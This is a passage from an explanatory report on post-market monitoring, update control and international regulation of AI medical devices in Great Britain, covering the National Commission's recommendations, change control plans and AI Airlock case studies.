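However, pooling can hide a fault that affects only one hospital. If the device missed 30% of cases at one hospital and 10% at the other 19, the pooled total would be about 22 misses, barely more than the expected 20. The network would need to keep separate figures for each hospital and check them on common conditions. Among 100 ordinary hip fractures, a problem like Stanford's would produce about 25 misses, compared with four or five in Adelaide.

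The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, describes a proposal for registries that combine results from many health systems and for periodic retests on existing data. Retesting a device on the same data can show whether the device has changed, but detecting changes in the patient population requires results from new patients.

### When the right diagnosis comes late or never

All these counts depend on knowing the right answer, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge can be "difficult or impossible to obtain" in live use. The hip-fracture researchers combined X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records, and followed patients for at least six months. A hospital that monitored to the same standard would learn of some errors half a year late. For many other conditions, a patient the device wrongly clears may go elsewhere or never be tested again.

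Liu and colleagues suggest using weaker evidence, such as staff feedback and records of harm, and stating its limits clearly. A hospital could also watch how often the device raises an alarm, which requires no diagnosis. If 140 of 1,000 hip X-rays showed a fracture, the program would flag about 138 at its Adelaide accuracy and 105 at its Stanford accuracy. A fall of that size would justify an investigation, although a month with fewer fractures could have the same effect. A radiologist could check more reliably by rereading a random sample of the X-rays the program had cleared, but this would take up some of the time the program was supposed to save.

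There may be no scan or operation that can confirm whether a therapy chatbot made an error. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a plan for a review of clinical trials, mentions questionnaires in which patients report harm after using a mental health chatbot. These could reveal distress that nobody else had seen, but not whether the chatbot caused it.

Hospitals also rarely measure how often their own staff make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues point out that UK screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease check the accuracy of the people who read the images, but most other services do not. A hospital deciding whether to withdraw a device therefore often has no human error rate to compare with the device's.

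### What the rules require

The audit is voluntary, but the Regulatory Horizons Council wanted firmer obligations. Its seventh recommendation concerns local validation and silent trials before use. Its eighth would make proactive, systematic monitoring "an essential condition of deployment", with the audit as one possible method. The Council also wanted Approved Bodies to pass all their performance and safety data to the MHRA to hold centrally, which could provide some of the pooling that a single hospital's audit lacks. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reports that the government accepted the seventh and eighth recommendations.

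Under the post-market surveillance regulations in force in Great Britain since June 2025, manufacturers must have a plan for monitoring each device and acting on any problems. They must report a serious incident to the MHRA within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include near misses that might have led to death or serious harm.

The regulations do not require the audit's subgroup or stress tests. Another limitation is that they apply to the manufacturer, while much of the evidence is in hospital records. If a hospital never connects a missed fracture with the manufacturer's program, the manufacturer cannot report it.

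### The National Commission's plan

The National Commission's recommendations of 10 September 2026 also cover the hospital's part. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence had drawn 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance. A later HTN article adds that 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance. People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so these figures do not measure opinion in the NHS as a whole.

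The Commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages. The UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the first stage to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use the model under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe enough for fuller authorisation. Monitoring would then continue throughout the device's working life. The public could look up a device's safety information, including harmful incidents, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers. HTN reports that these include fines for manufacturers that break the law. The Commission also wants more regular performance reports and a way for manufacturers to report declining performance, which could alert the regulator before anyone comes to harm.

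In their 2022 audit paper, Liu and colleagues also wanted monitoring to continue after approval, hospitals and manufacturers to share the work, and regulators to hear about errors that had not yet caused harm. The Commission goes further on publicity and enforcement. Liu and colleagues asked developers and users to share their findings, but did not propose a public database, fines or staged authorisation. Denniston co-wrote the audit paper and chaired the Commission, so some overlap is to be expected and is not evidence that Liu influenced the recommendations.

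The government accepted all 44 recommendations, but some of its first commitments are cautious. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), it will explore staged authorisation, which is not yet a promise to introduce it. The MHRA promised draft guidance on updates by December 2026 and will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. A timetable for all the recommendations, showing who is responsible for each, is due by spring 2027. The Health Research Authority reports that the next phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock will focus on post-market surveillance.

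### Who does the work and who is liable

Hospitals may not have the staff to do any of this. Liu and colleagues left open who should carry out an audit, because it takes clinical, computing and data skills that medical schools do not teach together. They wanted health services to train more staff, and noted that the radiologists' college for Australia and New Zealand had advised each imaging department to appoint a radiologist to audit its AI regularly.

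The Commission proposes tools to help hospitals judge whether they are ready, a shared collection of good practice, and contracts that specify what the manufacturer will do. These could save each hospital from inventing its own system, but someone would still have to review the errors. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

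Evidence from live NHS use is limited. In 2022 the Regulatory Horizons Council found very little evidence on the safety of AI devices outside pilot studies. In the government's 2026 announcement, Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has first-hand experience, but he gave no figures, and his company would benefit from a requirement for more monitoring.

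Sharing the work may also make it harder to tell who is at fault. A manufacturer could blame the hospital for poor monitoring, while the hospital could blame the manufacturer for a poor device. Patient Safety Learning reports that some respondents to the Commission's call for evidence wanted the clinician to be liable, some the hospital and others the manufacturer, while many wanted to divide liability according to the circumstances. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that an AI system has no legal personality in England and Wales, so an injured patient cannot sue the software. Liu's proposal for joint responsibility concerns safety work, and Liu has made no known statement on how courts should divide liability.

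The Commission wants contracts to set out each side's duties, partly so that front-line staff do not carry the whole burden. It also asks the health department to work with healthcare organisations so that patients who receive poor care can get redress. If a hospital at Stanford had installed the program with the Adelaide threshold, the manufacturer could have said the hospital should have tested it locally, and the hospital could have said the manufacturer chose the threshold. A useful contract would have to settle in advance who tests the threshold at each new site, who approves it, and who rechecks it when the scanners change.

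## Updates to algorithms and agreement between regulators

The makers of the hip-fracture program could respond to the Stanford results by retraining the model or lowering its threshold, but nobody would have tested the changed product in Adelaide. Every update to a medical AI device raises this problem, because the evidence for the old version may not apply to the new one. When a device is sold in several countries, their regulators may also disagree about whether the old evidence still applies.

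### Locked and adaptive algorithms

Some manufacturers rarely release a new version of a locked algorithm, while others plan an update every few months. An adaptive algorithm changes without a new release. If a program learned from every correction a radiologist made, the version in use on Friday could differ from the one the hospital tested on Monday, and two hospitals that bought the same product would soon have different versions.

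Planned releases let the manufacturer test each version before patients depend on it. The test must be thorough, because retraining can make a model better on average but worse for some patients. If the old version found 90 of 100 fractures and the new one finds 93, the new version may have found eight that the old one missed and missed five that it caught. If all five are subtle fractures, doctors have lost help with the cases where they need it most. With an algorithm that learns continuously, there is no obvious time to run this test.

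Even a locked product can change in practice. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), manufacturers told the regulator that a language model supplied by another company can alter a device's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. One cancer-detection program in the report had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed.

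Liu and her co-authors discussed continuously learning systems while writing CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI in 2020, but decided not to cover them because the technology was at an early stage and they knew of no real examples in healthcare. They planned to return to the subject in a later version of the guidelines. They also warned that any software change, deliberate or not, could affect safety after release, and they wanted clear version records and a sound plan for surveillance. They left continuously learning systems out for practical reasons, so the decision is not an argument for banning them, and it gives regulators no guidance on which updates to allow.

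### How a change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a regulator or Approved Body consider future updates when it first assesses the device. The plan sets out the expected changes, how they will be tested, which results would stop a release, how the manufacturer will monitor the new version, and how it will restore the old one if something goes wrong. A change outside the plan needs the usual review.

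NHS England drew up such a plan for Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts the summary a patient receives on leaving hospital. The plan covers changes to the tool's prompts, its reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring settings. Each type of change has its own trigger and required evidence, and a person must approve it. The team monitors how often the tool invents content, whether its statements match the patient's record, and whether it leaves anything out. An update can go ahead only if it meets the agreed thresholds on these measures.

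The US, Canadian and UK regulators agreed on five principles for these plans in 2023. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. The principles are not law, and the manufacturer and the assessor choose the thresholds.

The MHRA found that a change in performance can be statistically detectable without mattering to patients, and the reverse is also possible. In 100,000 cases of a common disease, a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 94.7% would be detectable, but it would mean only three more missed cases per thousand. In 40 cases of a rare disease, a fall from 95% to 85% could easily be due to chance, but if it were real, it would triple the number of missed cases.

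Small losses can also accumulate. If a plan allowed each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower the device's sensitivity from 95% to 90% and double the number of missed cases. Comparing every update with the originally approved version would prevent this.

### A new scanner and a new age group

For example, a hospital might buy a new model of X-ray machine whose images look slightly different, and the manufacturer of a hip-fracture program approved for adults might want to retrain the program on them. The patients, users and task would stay the same, so this update could fit within a PCCP. The plan might require a test on the new machine's images of 200 fractured and 200 healthy hips, with a minimum sensitivity of 93%. It should also require tests on images from the old machines, in case the program has become worse at reading those. If the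 new version failed, the hospital would keep using the old version, but not with the new machine.

Extending the program to children changes its intended purpose, because it changes which patients the program is for. Children's bones have growth plates, areas of cartilage that look like gaps on an X-ray, and a model trained on adults might mistake them for fractures. The manufacturer would need new evidence and a new review, even if early tests on children went well.

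The scanner example is harder to judge if the new machine is portable and paramedics use it in patients' homes. The retraining might be technically identical, but different people would act on the result, with no radiologist nearby. The MHRA concluded that the type of technical change is not enough to determine whether an update is significant. It gave the example of DeepX AI, a program that helps decide which skin lesions need urgent attention for possible cancer. Its makers explored whether clinicians could gradually stop confirming its results, which would remove the check on its mistakes without changing the model.

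### The law on updates in Great Britain

Because British law does not yet provide for PCCPs, the manufacturer must decide whether each change is significant, and a significant change can require the Approved Body to assess the device again. The main guidance is old, and the MHRA says that many manufacturers use newer EU guidance instead. The developer of PANProfiler Colorectal, a program that analyses images of bowel tissue, improved its training data and model without changing the intended purpose or risk class, but found no clear answer on when such an improvement counts as significant. Manufacturers might therefore delay useful updates by resubmitting every change out of caution, or carelessly release an important change without review.

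The MHRA published draft regulations in May 2026 that would give PCCPs a legal basis. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that an Approved Body would have to approve the plan, and the manufacturer could then make the changes listed in it without full recertification. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives December 2026 as the proposed adoption date and June 2027 as the expected start.

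The draft provisions exclude Class I devices, which already need no Approved Body review. Updates to these devices would still go unchecked unless the devices moved into a higher class.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also discussed these plans. According to its *Summary minutes* (2026), members asked what performance data regulators would see and whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology. They agreed on the need to consider how post-market surveillance should feed into the plans.

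### What the AI Airlock found

Manufacturers bring a device and a regulatory problem to the AI Airlock, and work on the problem with the MHRA and experts from Approved Bodies, the NHS, NICE and universities. Some products go through practical tests, while others are discussed only in workshops. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applications.

| Product | What it does | Main question |
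|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Turns consultations into clinical notes | When does note-taking become decision support? |
| Nu and Aegis | Coach people who are losing weight | When does wellness advice become medical? |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How can NHS data support monitoring and updates? |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can monitoring work with few patients? |
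| DeepX AI | Helps prioritise suspicious skin lesions | How can monitoring detect bias across skin tones? |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses bowel tissue for cancer detection | Which measures of accuracy are suitable? |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue for signs of cancer | How should retraining and updates work? |

The MHRA drew the findings from the manufacturers' case studies and the workshops. Liu sits on the Airlock's board, but this does not mean the findings reflect Liu's views.

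TORTUS's maker has registered it as a Class I device. About 39% of its real-world notes showed signs of content outside its intended purpose without active safeguards, and 20% did with them. These are possible departures, not cases of harm, but 20% is still a lot for a product that no independent body had to check. A safeguard against users manipulating the system worked in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate it. A filter for invented content worked in both settings.

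The company Numan presents its product Nu as a wellness tool, but planned to have it explain users' blood test results. The MHRA found that features which seem harmless individually, such as remembering symptoms and personalising advice, can together make a product look like a medical device. Reviewing each new feature separately would miss this.

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants thought advice to walk 10,000 steps a day was ordinary lifestyle advice, but could become medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They also thought a disclaimer was not enough if a product in fact gave diagnoses. The MHRA has not adopted these opinions as policy.

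Clinicians may also check a device's output less carefully as they come to trust it, so a safety check that worked in the first month may be weaker a year later. The Airlock participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing the output and how much they edit it. This could provide a warning, although a shorter review might only mean that the clinician has become faster.

An independent evaluation found that participants valued the programme but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. A third phase is funded for three years from April 2026.

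### The case for shared decisions

Disagreement between regulators makes updates harder. If one country allows a new version and another requires a full review, the manufacturer must delay the update in the second country or support two versions. Common rules would let manufacturers prepare one set of evidence for several markets, and patients might get the improved device sooner.

Regulators can agree on the evidence they want while making separate decisions. They can also cooperate more closely through reliance, where a regulator uses another country's assessment in its own decision, or recognition, where it accepts the other country's decision as sufficient. The World Health Organization's 2023 report, which Liu supported, fits the first and loosest approach. It lists matters for regulators to consider, including documentation, data quality, and testing a device for its intended purpose,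 and leaves each country to make its own rules.

Liu has also spoken to the AI for health group of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Her slides, *Development and Deployment of AI in the UK NHS*, describe a UK service that brings together guidance from several public bodies so that developers can find out which rules apply. They do not discuss whether the UK should accept foreign approvals.

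In its 2022 report, the Regulatory Horizons Council called for international collaboration and harmonisation, and saw a chance for the UK to lead on both innovation and patient safety.

The main objection to relying on a foreign approval is that it may rest on weak evidence, or on good evidence about different patients. Even a device with the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere can be much less useful in a new setting. If a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 82% of its alarms would be correct in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. In a screening programme where 1% have it, only about 15% would be correct.

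Foreign data can also fill gaps. The makers of DeepX AI asked whether they could use data from abroad to monitor its performance on skin tones that are scarce in UK data. For rare diseases, one country may never have enough patients to test an algorithm reliably. These are good reasons for sharing evidence, but not for accepting another country's decision without checking it.

### What Great Britain accepts from abroad

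The draft 2026 regulations would introduce reliance on approvals from the US, Canada and Australia. Software would get more scrutiny than many other devices. The MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) explains that an Approved Body would have to:

- confirm the foreign approval, the device's British risk class and compliance with British requirements
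- review the surveillance plan and any safety and performance data from the past five years
- check that differences between the two countries do not make the device less safe or effective
- assess any PCCP.

A device would not qualify if the foreign regulator had itself relied on another country's approval. This prevents a weak assessment from passing through several countries unchecked.

The MHRA originally planned to exclude software cleared through the US 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Rory Trust reports in *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach* that the government has reversed this plan. The change makes the British check more important, because similarity to an older US product is weak evidence of how an AI device will perform in an NHS hospital.

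The government plans to go further for devices approved in the EU. On 21 October 2026, the MHRA announced that Great Britain would indefinitely accept devices with a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU law, if they comply with current EU device regulations. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that these devices would need no extra British review before sale, and that the plan still needs legislation. It would affect most of the market, because over 90% of devices reach Great Britain through CE marking, according to DAC Beachcroft.

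Oddly, an Approved Body would then check whether a US-approved AI device suits British conditions, but nobody would have to do so before an EU-approved one is sold. The MHRA's consultation *Medical devices regulations* proposed a partial solution, a reliance route for EU-approved devices that British law puts in a higher risk class. For other EU-approved devices, local validation would be the main safeguard before use.

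The MHRA wants to keep its own approval route for innovative products that are new to the market, including AI. A manufacturer could still seek EU approval first and then sell in Great Britain without using that route. In that case, EU rules would largely determine which updates reached British patients.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Morgan Lewis notes in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) that manufacturers will still have to comply with both the AI Act and device law, and it expects the EU to add AI requirements to its device rules. If Great Britain recognises EU approvals indefinitely, it will also accept devices approved under future EU rules that it has no vote on.
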